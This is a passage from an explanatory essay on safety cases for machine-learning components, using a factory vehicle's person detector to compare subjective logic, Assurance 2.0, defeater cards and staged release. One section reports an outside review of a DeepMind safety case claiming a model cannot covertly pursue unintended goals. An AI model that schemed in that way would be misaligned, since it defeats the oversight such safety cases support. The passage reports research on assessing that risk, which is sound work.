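- belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)
- disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)
- uncertainty = *W* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)
- expected chance of success = belief + base rate × uncertainty

The prior weight controls how quickly the data override the base rate. The base rate here is the chance of success, so 0.5 is neutral and 0 is the most pessimistic value. The next table applies the formulas to four records.

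| Record | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected success, base rate 0.5 | Expected success, base rate 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 failure | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 5 successes, 17 failures | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 18 successes | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

With no data, the expected chance of success equals the base rate. Subjective logic does not set the base rate, so an assessor who wants missing evidence to count as risk must choose a pessimistic one. For the factory's steam and low light, a base rate of 0 gives the earlier total of about 0.0102. The neutral base rate gives about 0.0052, and a base rate of 0.9 gives about 0.0012, the same as the expert's bound.

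With a prior weight of 2, the neutral setting is the same as a uniform prior. That setting could be too generous or too harsh for steam, and an assessor should defend it like any other estimate.

With the usual prior weight, a pessimistic base rate also loses its influence quickly. After 18 encounters in steam without a failure, the expected failure rate falls from 1 to 0.1. With a prior weight of 20, the same drop would take 180 such encounters. An expected rate also gives less assurance than an upper bound. By the classical method, 18 encounters without a failure support a failure rate below 0.1 at only about 85% confidence.

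### CUBICS

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) combine subjective logic with the division into situations. Their method keeps one opinion about the component for each combination of conditions, such as rain at night, and another set of opinions about how often each condition occurs. It then combines them into an overall opinion. Field data can update both sets, for example data collected while the component runs without controlling the vehicle.

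When it is unclear which situation an observation belongs to, CUBICS divides the observation among the possible situations according to their probabilities. If the factory's sensors indicate an 80% chance of steam when the detector misses someone, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to the steam record and 0.2 to the clear-air record.

Herd and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with known failure rates. The simulation ran for 5,000 cycles and covered eight situations, defined by rain, wind and time of day. The estimates approached the true rates and correctly remained more uncertain for rare situations. The program was always given the current situation, so this test did not check how the method divides observations into situations.

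They then tested the YOLOv12 detector on real road images from the BDD100K dataset. Across all conditions, it found 16,101 people and missed 8,549, so its expected success rate was 0.653. The rate on clear days was almost the same, at 0.650, but the overall figure hid lower rates in worse conditions. The rate was 0.581 on rainy nights and only 0.25 in fog at dawn or dusk, based on 22 people. With so few cases, the fog estimate also depended on the base rate, rising from 0.217 to 0.283 as the base rate increased from 0.1 to 0.9.

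One truck appeared in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The raw success rate was zero, while CUBICS gave an expected rate of 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67. CUBICS's estimate is a sensible way to flag the need for more tests. But it would be odd to credit the detector with finding a third of such trucks when deciding whether to release a vehicle, since it missed the only one in the data.

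When Herd and colleagues combined the situations, the overall success rate was again 0.653, but the uncertainty was about 21 times as large. The rate stayed the same because the weights matched how often each condition appeared in the dataset. The method changes the overall estimate only if the weights reflect a different mix of conditions. If half of the people a car met were in clear daylight and half in fog at dawn or dusk, the expected success rate would be about 0.45.

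### Thin records and misfiled evidence

Observations assigned to the wrong condition can badly distort the estimates for conditions with little data. Herd and colleagues moved between 0% and 50% of the clear-day evidence into other conditions and found that the estimates for those conditions rose. They concluded that such mistakes mostly make the method less useful and do not lead to false confidence. But the problem seems more serious for rare conditions. Based on their counts, if just 1% of the clear-day evidence, about 42 cases, went into the record for fog at dawn or dusk, the expected success rate there would double to about 0.51 and the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030.

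Dividing observations between conditions can cause the same problem. Suppose the factory's sensors always leave a 1% chance of steam, even in clear air. After 10,000 successes in clear air, the steam record would contain 100 successes, although the detector had never been tested on anyone in steam. The factory should count an encounter toward the steam record only if it has confirmed that there was steam.

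Dividing test data into more specific situations leaves fewer tests in each. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 situations, so 5,000 tests would provide fewer than five per situation on average. Broader categories mix unlike cases. Herd and colleagues give the example of failures that cluster among people in dark clothing at night.

One remedy is to use evidence from one situation when estimating the failure rate in another. Tunctürk and colleagues did this with two groups of chemicals, those with one hazard statement and those with several. No model failed on the first group, but the upper bound on the failure rate for that group ranged from 0.08 for the best model to 0.14 for the worst, because the models performed differently on the second group. Sharing evidence was cautious here, since failures on the harder group raised a model's estimated failure rate on the easier one. In the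 factory, good results in daylight would instead lower the estimated failure rate in steam. An assessor should allow that only if there is reason to think the detector works similarly in both conditions.

### Updating confidence during operation

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) uses subjective logic to raise confidence in a safety claim slowly when things go well and lower it at once when they don't. The example is a detector for traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before release, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. The team then raised the uncertainty because the test data might not have been good enough.

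In a driving simulator, a monitor checked the detector in groups of ten frames, counting a frame as a violation if the detector missed at least half of the nearby cones. The method added each group's evidence to the old opinion, which reduced the uncertainty. If the group contained violations, it then moved some of the belief to disbelief. Ordinary Bayesian updating would only have added the new counts, so a few failures after a long good record would hardly have changed the estimate.

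Herd, Heinemann and colleagues reported results for three simulated drives. Belief fell in the drive with repeated violations and rose in the one without any. The third, a short drive at night, left some uncertainty because it provided too little evidence.

The rule works well as an alarm, but the number it produces is not a failure probability, because the size of the penalty is a design choice. Using the number as the steam figure in the factory's weighted sum would be a mistake. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest using it to trigger actions such as human oversight or retraining. There is a separate dispute about whether engineers can carry such opinions up through a whole safety argument.

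The choice of what counts as a success matters just as much. Under the published rule, a detector that misses four cones out of ten in every frame never commits a violation, so confidence in it keeps rising. A frame with no cones also counts as a success, so a factory that copied the rule would become more confident in its person detector every time the vehicle drove down an empty aisle. The factory should count only encounters with people. The simulator provided the position of every cone, but the factory would need an independent way to know that someone was there, such as a laser scanner or people to review the video.

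### Unlisted situations, wrong weights and drift

A weighted sum covers only the situations on the factory's list. The factory could add a category for everything else and assume that the detector always fails there, but it would still have to estimate how often such cases occur. If it reviewed video of 30,000 encounters and found none outside its list, it could be 95% confident that unlisted situations make up less than 1 encounter in 10,000, which adds at most 0.0001 to the pfd. With only 300 encounters, the limit would be 1 in 100, which is ten times the whole target.

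The weights are also estimates. Burton points out that nobody can fully describe the mix of inputs a complex system will meet, so any measured failure rate is an approximation. Tunctürk and colleagues propose giving each weight a range that narrows as records accumulate. If 2 of the factory's 200 recorded encounters were in steam or low light, their formula with a prior weight of 2 puts the share of such encounters between about 1% and 2%. At 2%, the expert's bound leads to a total of about 0.0022 instead of 0.0012. The range does not include chance variation, so the real share could easily be higher. If it were 3%, a sample of 200 encounters would still include two or fewer in steam or low light about 6% of the time.

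Simulation can fill in missing situations, but He, Fan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* that its results may understate the risk if the simulated conditions differ from the real ones. They also separate conditions that don't depend on the machine, such as the weather, from those that do. For example, workers who learn that the vehicle always stops for them may step out closer in front of it, and the old records would then give the wrong weights. In such cases, He, Fan and colleagues recommend assuming the worst reasonable behaviour.

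The detector's performance can change too. CUBICS gives old and new observations equal weight. Suppose the detector handles 10,000 encounters without a miss, and then its lens gets dirty and it misses 50 people in the next 1,000. Its current failure rate is 5%, but its rate over all 11,000 encounters is less than 0.5%. Zhao recommends stating, for every reliability claim, which version and conditions it covers and which changes require a new assessment.

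The factory could instead count only the latest 1,000 encounters, which would reveal the problem with the lens. But only about ten of those would be in steam or low light, so the factory would discard most of its evidence about the conditions for which it has the least.

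## Recording gaps as open objections instead of numbers

Nobody had tested the detector in steam and low light, but the factory's weighted sum needed a failure probability for that condition. A manager who sees only the total can't tell that this condition accounts for most of it, or that a few hours of tests might resolve the uncertainty.

An assessor could instead write down a question, "Does the detector find people in steam and low light?", and withhold approval until somebody answers it. Nobody has to invent a probability, and the team can see from the question what work to do.

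The best reason to keep the question separate is that good evidence about something else can't hide it. Suppose the expert thinks the detector misses at most 9% of people in steam and low light. The total is then 0.00108, just over the limit of 0.001. If more daylight tests halve both daylight bounds, the total drops to 0.00099 and the vehicle passes, although nobody has learned anything about steam. That is reasonable if the expert has good grounds for the 9%, but the total would be the same if the expert had guessed.

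### Assurance deficits and the confidence argument

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) uses the term "assurance deficit" for a gap in knowledge that weakens confidence in a safety argument. It recommends that developers write two separate arguments. The safety argument is about the system, for example that the vehicle stops for people because the detector finds them. The confidence argument explains why the safety argument, including its tests and reasoning, should be believed. Developers had usually mixed the two, which made the combined argument long and hard to follow.

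Markers called assurance claim points connect the safety argument to the confidence argument. Developers can place a marker on a piece of evidence, on background information or on a step of reasoning. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) describes the method. For a marked step of reasoning, developers argue that it has credible support, that they have identified its deficits, and that the remaining deficits are acceptable. In a very large safety case, they may have time to do this only where the risk is greatest.

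A marker on the factory's daytime test report would make the developers list the missing tests in steam and low light, and either fill the gap or defend it. Guidance from the University of York gives four ways to manage a deficit: change the design or requirements, restrict how people use the system, collect the missing information, or accept the risk. The factory could add a laser scanner, keep the vehicle out of steam, run the tests, or sign off on the risk. Signing off takes the least work, so this approach depends heavily on how hard reviewers press for reasons.

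### Confidence from removing doubts

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein proposed that confidence in a claim should grow only when developers remove a reason to doubt it. The idea comes from the philosopher Francis Bacon, and its use in safety cases is known as eliminative argumentation. Developers list the reasons to doubt a claim, called defeaters, then look for evidence that each one is false.

| Kind of defeater | What it challenges | Example for the factory's detector |
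|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | The detector misses people who kneel |
| Undercutting | The reasoning from evidence to claim | Success in daylight does not imply success in steam |
| Undermining | The evidence | The test results come from an older version of the software |

Goodenough and colleagues illustrate the method with a program made of four blocks of code. Each block might contain an error so gross that any run of the block would reveal it, which gives four doubts. One successful test runs three of the blocks and removes three of the four doubts, and they write this result as 3/4.

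Goodenough and colleagues prefer to report the test's effect as a change from 0/4 to 3/4, because it shows how many reasons for doubt the test has removed. The 3/4 is not a 75% probability. If each block had a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an error, the probability that the program had none would rise from 99.6% before the test to 99.9% after it.

The score is easy to misread. Including doubts about the reasoning and about the test itself changed it to 4/8, so a team that looks harder for doubts can end up with a worse-looking score. The score also depends on how the team divides the argument. A team that counts the program's two possible paths from start to finish gets 1/2 from the same test, with one doubt left either way.

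Goodenough and colleagues therefore warn against comparing scores and acknowledge that a simple count doesn't reflect how likely or important each doubt is. A factory that removed nine trivial doubts but never tested in steam would score 9/10, so the list of doubts is more useful than the count.

If developers can't remove a doubt, they can fix the system or narrow the claim. For a system that sometimes fails in the cold, they might claim only that it works above freezing. The factory could claim only that its detector works in daylight and clear air, but it would then have to keep the vehicle out of steam. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that engineers have since used eliminative argumentation on real systems, including the one that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

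### Logic before probability in Assurance 2.0

Under Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, reviewers should approve a safety case only if they are confident that no remaining doubt would change their decision. Some doubts may remain, as long as the reviewers know about them and have good reason to think they don't matter.

Reviewers first check that every step in the argument is deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true too. If the smaller claims only make the larger one likely, the step is wrong or a claim is missing.

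The factory's developers might argue that the detector finds people in clear view and people who are partly hidden in daylight, so it finds people throughout the factory. That conclusion follows deductively only if they add the premise that these two situations cover every encounter. The premise is false because some encounters happen in steam. The missing tests therefore show up as a gap in the argument before anyone estimates a probability.

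Reviewers also separate what a test measured from what the developers want it to prove. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in aircraft that had returned from combat, and found more per square foot on the fuselage (1.73) than on the engines (1.11). Armouring the fuselage on this basis would have been a mistake, because the counts covered only planes that had survived. The statistician Abraham Wald advised armouring the places with few holes, since planes hit there had tended not to come back. The factory would make a similar mistake if it took "finds people in our tests" to mean "finds people in our factory".

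### Searching for defeaters

Developers and reviewers then look for reasons the argument might still be wrong. Anyone can attach a doubt to any part of it, even a vague worry that somebody sharpens later. The doubt doesn't have to concern something on a standard list of tasks, so a reviewer can object to the factory's training record even though MIL-STD-882E's list doesn't mention training data.

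*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) treats a challenged claim as unsupported until somebody investigates the doubt. Every claim that depends on that claim also counts as unsupported, up to the claim that the system is safe.

The factory can't claim that its detector works in steam, but it has no evidence that the detector fails there either. A default rating of HIGH doesn't distinguish an unsupported claim from a false one.

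If an investigation confirms a doubt, the developers have to change the argument, and perhaps the vehicle, unless they can show that the flaw is insignificant. If it refutes the doubt, the exchange stays in the record for later reviewers with the same worry. People can also challenge the refutation, which reopens the doubt. For example, a manager might reply that steam never reaches the aisles where people walk, and a night worker might object that the manager checked only in summer.

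### Sorting the doubts that remain

Some doubts remain because removing them is impossible or would cost too much. Bloomfield and Rushby compare the risk from each doubt with a threshold for concern. The risk depends on how likely the team is to be wrong in setting the doubt aside, and on the worst possible consequence.

| Class | Meaning | What the team must do |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One doubt alone exceeds the threshold | Remove it or reduce its risk |
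| Minor | One doubt alone is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | Keep track of how many there are |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts stays below the threshold in total | May leave them |
| Negligible | Even many doubts of this kind stay below the threshold | May leave them |

For example, an automatic code checker may produce warnings that people have to judge, and each judgement could be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 10 such doubts might be acceptable but 100 might not.

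A single significant doubt blocks the safety case, however strong the other evidence is.

Sorting doubts by whether they exceed a threshold still requires some estimate of their size, and someone has to choose the threshold. A rough estimate is often enough, though, and the reasoning stays attached to each doubt.

### The low-light tests and the training record

Suppose the factory uses its target of 1 failure in 1,000 encounters as the threshold for a significant doubt. If the detector missed everyone in steam and low light, its overall failure probability would be at least 1 in 100, ten times the threshold. Nobody can rule that out, so the doubt is significant. Another 100,000 daylight encounters without a failure would not change that, but failure-free encounters in steam and low light could, perhaps leaving only a minor doubt, such as whether steam is thicker in winter than it was during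 the tests.

The training record is a less obvious case. A complete record would support the claim that the training images included the kinds of people who work at the factory, but it wouldn't protect anyone by itself. The team could restore the record, or drop that claim and test the detector in staged encounters with people who crouch, carry loads and wear the factory's overalls. If the detector finds them reliably, it matters much less whether the training images included people like them.

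Without the record, nobody can check whether the developers tested the detector on images they had also used to train it, which would inflate the test results. Staged encounters avoid this problem because their images are new. A reviewer might reasonably treat the missing record as significant until the staged tests are complete, and as minor afterwards.

Under conservative Bayesian inference, the factory could make up for the incomplete record with more clean encounters of any kind, as long as they matched normal use, whereas extra encounters help under Assurance 2.0 only if they settle the questions that a complete record would have settled.

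### Stating how strong the knowledge is

Risk researchers have suggested keeping the rating but adding a statement about the knowledge behind it. Two detectors might both have an estimated failure probability of 1 in 1,000, one based on thousands of encounters without a failure and the other on an expert's hunch. A reader who saw only the number couldn't tell which estimate had more evidence behind it.

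The risk researcher Terje Aven proposed assessing the strength of the knowledge behind a rating, as Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) explain in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic to assess confidence in claims*. Knowledge counts as strong only if the assumptions are very reasonable, experts broadly agree, there are enough reliable data, and models are known to predict the phenomena well. The factory's hazard log might then read "Remote, with weak knowledge about steam and low light", so a manager would see both the rating and the main reason to distrust it.

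Hafver and colleagues, most of them from the Norwegian assurance company DNV, adapted this idea to safety cases for ESREL, a European conference on safety and reliability. They ask four things about the evidence for each basic claim:

- Does enough representative evidence point the same way, and has the team looked for evidence against the claim?
- Is the interpretation clear and uncontroversial?
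- Does the evidence come from a trusted source without a conflict of interest?
- Did the team use sound methods correctly?

If all four answers are yes, the assessor marks the claim true or false. Otherwise the claim is uncertain, unless the team can safely assume it, for instance because the team can detect when the assumption fails and respond.

The assessor then works up through the argument. If the justification for a step is false or uncertain, the step's conclusion is uncertain, however strong the evidence below it. In one example, a learned tool looks for cracks in photographs of a structure, and its developers want to show that it does as well as experts who inspect the structure up close. There is strong evidence that the tool matches experts who look at the same photographs. But experts might find more cracks in person than in photographs, and nobody has established whether they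 do, so the main claim remains uncertain.

Hafver and colleagues show how to turn their rule into a probability by scoring complete ignorance as 0.5, but they advise against doing so. If the evidence for a claim is 95% convincing and its justification is 60% convincing, the formula gives 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.77. This result looks precise even though the 0.5 only represents ignorance.

The method's developers have not yet tested it on real safety cases. It gives trivial and serious doubts the same label, and they say nobody should accept an argument while any uncertainty remains. In practice, a team would probably need something like Assurance 2.0's classes to decide when to stop.

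### Why learned components need words and numbers

Burton and Herd (2023) argue in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* that a learned component needs both statistical and qualitative arguments. They call the unknown difference between the measured failure rate and the rate in service the "assurance gap". Statistics can narrow this gap only if the sample is relevant, and developers have to argue in words that it is.

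Burton and Herd use a four-level scale of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow. The first two levels are chance variation and statistical confidence, which a team can express in numbers. The third is about whether the evidence is complete and relevant, and the fourth is about whether anyone understands how the situation works. Numbers become harder to justify at each higher level, and at the fourth a team has to rely mainly on judgement. Thousands of clean encounters could show how well the factory's detector works by day, but not whether the results apply in steam or whether anyone has listed all the conditions in the factory.

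More data may not help with these higher levels. Burton and Herd give the example of a system that recognises pedestrians, whose developers can't fully define what a pedestrian looks like. They suggest requiring the system to detect every obstacle, human or not. The factory could likewise have its vehicle stop for anything in its path, though it would then stop unnecessarily more often.

Recording gaps only in words is not enough either, because the factory's target is a failure rate, and no review of documents can show that the detector meets it.

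### Defeater cards

An objection is useful to later reviewers only if they can find out who raised it and what happened next. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for this. They reviewed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, and organised the form around what, why, who, when, where and how. A shortened card for the factory might look like this:

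| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim affected | The detector finds people in the vehicle's path |
| Objection | Nobody has tested it in steam or low light |
| Severity | Significant: the failure probability could be 1 in 100 or worse |
| Mitigation | Run staged tests at night and in steam |
| Remaining risk | Unknown until the tests are complete |
| Look again when | The software, lighting or source of steam changes |
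| Status | Open |

One example from Gohar and colleagues is a drone that combines a camera, radar and radio signals to avoid other aircraft. Its safety argument was based on the assumption that several sensors would make up for one another's mistakes. But combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify errors they share. The card includes a fix that stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun, along with a note that it doesn't work on every model of drone.

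The same card also lists cloud and radar clutter as causes, which the fix does not address. A reviewer can spot this quickly because the causes and the fix are on one page. Gohar and colleagues have not yet run user studies on whether cards improve reviews.

### An outside review of a DeepMind safety case

In April 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. In that safety case, Google DeepMind had argued that one of its AI models lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six reviewers spent about four person-months examining the argument with Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield helped devise.

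DeepMind had itself listed defeaters and called them important, but it maintained that the safety case would hold in the near future. The reviewers inferred that DeepMind considered the risks acceptable, but they found no estimate of those risks and no explanation of why they were acceptable. In their view, nobody can accept a safety case's residual risks while it has unmitigated defeaters.

The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it only as research. They also praised it as unusually explicit. This criticism would have been harder to make if DeepMind had listed no defeaters.

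Two of the reviewers tried to weigh the evidence formally by estimating how much more likely each result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They found the exercise valuable but did not find its outputs directly useful. The team reported its verdicts in words, such as "weak confirmation", partly because the numbers would have been highly subjective.

### Are open objections easier to ignore than numbers?

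A busy manager can overlook a page of open questions at the back of a safety case and sign it. A failure probability above the limit is harder to overlook, and a default rating of HIGH at least sends the decision to a senior official. A list of doubts can even make a weak safety case look candid. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team leaves out serious doubts, misclassifies them, or selects the ones that make its argument look strong.

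This criticism is fair for lists that have no consequences, but under Assurance 2.0, an open defeater leaves the safety claim unsupported. To approve the system, someone has to resolve the doubt or write down why its risk is below the threshold, and others can challenge that reason.

A gap recorded as a number can be easier to approve without scrutiny. If the factory's expert lowers the bound for steam and low light from 0.1 to 0.08, the vehicle passes, and few people who read the total would notice why. The sentence "we have not tested in steam, and we accept the risk" would be much harder to miss.

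The blocking rule doesn't help with doubts that nobody raises. The software tool for Assurance 2.0 treats each step as sound unless someone objects, so a team that never looks for problems can produce an argument with no recorded objections. Developers also have a reason not to look, because each doubt they record creates work and may delay the release.

In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) lists confirmation bias among the weaknesses of current practice, along with safety cases that developers write after the fact or treat as paperwork. He expects a better process to help more than new notations, and in his method, developers look for ways the system may be unsafe.

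Outsiders may find it easier to spot doubts that a team has missed. Barrett and colleagues tried to show that DeepMind's system was not safe to deploy. They challenged one of DeepMind's premises, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, by citing a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. Gohar and colleagues recommend outside assessment, as well as automated searches of logs and past failures for missed doubts.

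If any objection can block approval, critics can stop a safety case with a vague worry as easily as with a well-founded one. Gohar and colleagues therefore want every card to include a rationale for raising a defeater and for dismissing it. A reviewer who objects that steam may hide people should have to explain where and how often this could happen, and a manager who dismisses the objection should have to name the tests or records that answer it.

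## Releasing a system under limits while evidence accumulates

Some objections to a safety case can only be answered by using the system. The factory can stage encounters in steam, but no test can reproduce the habits people form after working beside the vehicle for a year and learning that it always stops for them. Requiring that evidence before approval would prevent the system from ever being approved.

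The alternative is to approve a small amount of use in easy conditions, limit the harm a failure could do there, and collect the missing evidence during that use. The case for this is strongest when the new system would replace something more dangerous, because people may die from what is already in use while developers are still testing the replacement.

### RAND's comparison of early and late release

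Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated how many people might die while the United States waited for better self-driving cars. They modelled road deaths in 500 scenarios, which differed in how quickly people bought the cars and how quickly the cars improved, among other things. Their report, *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), compares two of the scenarios.

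| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year the cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The early cars improve until they are about 90% safer than human drivers in 2035, five years before the late cars go on sale. Waiting did not save more lives in the long run in any of the 500 scenarios.

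This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it barely addresses missing evidence. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, point out that the model assumes the cars' safety is known at release. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 70% chance that the cars are 10% safer than human drivers and a 30% chance that they are 50% more dangerous. The regulator should then expect 8% more deaths per mile at first. Early release might still save lives in the long run, but only if somebody notices if the cars are more dangerous and then fixes or withdraws them.

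Kalra thought the right time to release the cars was probably after they beat the average driver but before they were nearly perfect. She favored waiting partly because a public backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry. She also said that nobody yet knew how to tell, before widespread use, whether a car had reached a given level of safety.

The argument from delay also depends on what the system replaces. Self-driving cars would replace human drivers, and more than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. But if the factory's staff now move parts by hand without serious accidents, delaying the vehicle would cost money but would not lead to more deaths.

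### Koopman and Wagner's four conditions

Koopman and Wagner accept that a developer will have to release a self-driving car before being confident that the car is safe enough. They imagine a generous test programme with 10 billion simulated miles, 100 million miles of recorded road data to feed the simulations, and 10 million miles of road tests to check them. Even if nothing went wrong, many rare events would be missing from the data.

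Suppose there are 100 kinds of dangerous event, and each happens once every 100 million miles on average. The recorded data will probably miss about 37 of them. Together, those 37 will happen about once every 2.7 million miles. If one in 30 of these events killed someone, they would cause a death every 81 million miles, which is worse than the record of human drivers.

Koopman and Wagner would allow release if the available evidence supports a reasonable expectation of safety and the developer meets four conditions:

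- It has done as much analysis, simulation and testing as is reasonably practicable.
- It has followed good engineering practice, including established standards for the conventional software.
- It monitors the cars in use and fixes problems after near misses, without waiting for crashes.
- It has a strong and open safety culture.

They say a developer may not justify setting a low standard at release by promising that later updates will fix the bugs, or justify neglecting ordinary software safety on the grounds that good practice for machine learning is still developing.

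The monitoring should test specific claims in the safety case. If the factory claims that its vehicle never runs in steam, it should count any minutes when the vehicle does. If it claims that the detector finds everyone, it needs an independent record of who was there. Salako and Muhammad describe a large US trial of connected-vehicle safety systems that recorded sensor data ten times a second, along with video. Analysts later used the recordings to identify valid alerts, false alarms and missed dangers.

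An outside assessor can check the amount of testing fairly easily, but a safety culture is much harder to verify. This is a weakness because the other promises depend on that culture after release.

### Confidence bootstrapping

A developer still has to decide how much use to allow at each stage. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses aircraft as an example. The Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights, but the tests before an aircraft's certification might include only 1,000 flights. Those tests can't support a prediction about the aircraft's whole life, but they may support one about the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Those six months then provide evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

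*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) turns this idea into a calculation. The calculation uses conservative Bayesian inference, so the expert has to state only one belief. In the simplest version, that belief is the probability *P* that the system has no design fault that could ever cause a mishap.

Suppose the system has handled *n* demands without a mishap and its owner wants it to handle *m* more. If the system does have a fault, its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is some unknown *q*. The chance that the next *m* demands pass safely is then:

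[*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^(*n* + *m*)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^*n*]

As before, the method assumes the least favourable value, which here is a *q* low enough to have caused no mishap so far but high enough to cause one soon.

For example, suppose an expert is 90% confident that the system has no such fault, and the owner wants five times as much future operation as past operation. In the worst case, a faulty system had about a 69% chance of getting through the past period without a mishap, but has a 16% chance of getting through the next one. The clean record reduces the expert's doubt from 10% to about 7%, so the chance of a mishap in the next period is about 6%.

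Bishop and colleagues call the amount of future operation that meets the chosen confidence level the "confidence horizon". The table expresses it as a multiple of past operation and shows the prior confidence each multiple requires. The last column converts the multiple into calendar time for a fleet that grows at a steady rate, since a larger fleet uses up the permitted operation sooner.

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Prior confidence needed for 90% confidence in no mishap | For 95% | For 99% | Multiple in calendar time, steadily growing fleet |
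|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% | 1 |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% | 1.45 |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% | 2.32 |

In one example, five restricted-site vehicles run for two years without a mishap. With 92% prior confidence, this supports another 600 vehicle-months of operation at 95% confidence. The five vehicles would take ten years to use up those vehicle-months, but if ten new vehicles joined every month, the fleet would use them up in about ten months. If the owner instead added three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the fleet would always have at least about 15 months of supported operation ahead.

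Because few people would believe that a self-driving car has no dangerous faults, Bishop and colleagues instead start with 80% confidence that its accident rate is at most one per 100 million kilometres, which is low enough to ignore during a short pilot. If one car drives for a month without a mishap, three cars can drive for the next month with at most about a 10% chance of a mishap. If that month also goes well, the developer can run nine cars in the third. The approximation holds for only about the first 100 vehicle-months.

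### The factory vehicle at walking speed

The factory could start with one vehicle at walking speed, in daylight and clear air. The vehicle would have the laser scanner, the pressure-sensitive bumper and a sensor that stops it if the light fades or steam appears. An expert might then be 92% confident that it has no fault that would ever make it injure someone under these limits. The learned detector alone could not justify that confidence, but simple devices at low speed might, because engineers can check them thoroughly.

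The team begins with 200 staged encounters while an attendant holds a stop button, and counts any necessary stop as a mishap. If there are none, the factory can allow 1,000 ordinary encounters with 95% confidence that nobody will be hurt. At 50 encounters a day, that takes 20 working days. These 1,200 encounters then support another 6,000, which would take one vehicle 120 days or three vehicles 40.

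During this time, the factory compares the detector's output with the scanner's. If the detector misses someone, the scanner stops the vehicle before it injures them, and the factory records the failure. If the expert's earlier 90% belief in a pfd of 1 in 10,000 also holds for daylight, the factory needs 2,663 clean encounters for 99% confidence in a pfd of 1 in 1,000, and would reach that number during the 6,000-encounter stage.

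That result would apply only in daylight and at walking speed. A faster vehicle has to detect people from farther away and has less time to correct a miss. The scanner may also no longer stop it in time. The factory should therefore treat an increase in speed as a new stage with its own tests.

Low light also needs separate evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a method for counting some of the evidence from one setting toward another. In its example, a vehicle has handled 200 scenarios in a new setting without a failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises confidence that the vehicle meets the requirement from 84.4% to about 89.9%. Further evidence from the old setting has little effect, because the assessor's prior beliefs limit how far it can raise confidence.

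The example assumes 90% confidence that the new setting is no worse than the old one, partly because the new setting has fewer adverse scenarios. The factory would be moving from easy conditions to hard ones, so it could not justify the same assumption. It could instead have a person drive the vehicle in low light while the detector runs without controlling the vehicle, and count how many people the detector misses.

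### Arguing that a benefit justifies the risk

Limited release still exposes people to more risk than a finished safety case would allow, so someone has to justify the extra risk. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, explains how to write this justification. A team needs one when it has tried to meet its safety requirements, including by redesign, and still can't. The team must show that the extra risk is not excessive, and that it is either temporary and offset by a future improvement, or permanent and justified by other benefits.

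SCSC recommends six parts:

1. Define the risk, including how long it will last and how confident the team is in that date.
2. Explain why it isn't practicable to reduce the risk further.
3. Describe the expected benefits.
4. Compare the risks with the benefits, including assumptions and evidence against the team's conclusion.
5. Explain how the team will monitor the risk and what will trigger action.
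6. Recommend whether to accept it.

The comparison is easiest when the risks and benefits are in the same units. According to an early US estimate, airbags had saved 4,000 people and caused 60 deaths in crashes that would otherwise have been survivable. In remote parts of Scotland, a system that switches on airfield lights from a distance lets medical flights land when the airfield is closed. A fault could contribute to a crash, but the operator expects the flights to save more lives than would be lost in crashes.

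For the factory, the second part is the hardest. Staged encounters could provide the missing evidence on steam and low light in about a quarter of a night, so the team can't argue that further risk reduction is impracticable. The team could make that argument about habits that workers develop over a year. Limited release is a reasonable way to collect evidence that only use can provide, but it doesn't justify skipping tests that the team could run beforehand.

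### AI developers and dangers they cannot rule out

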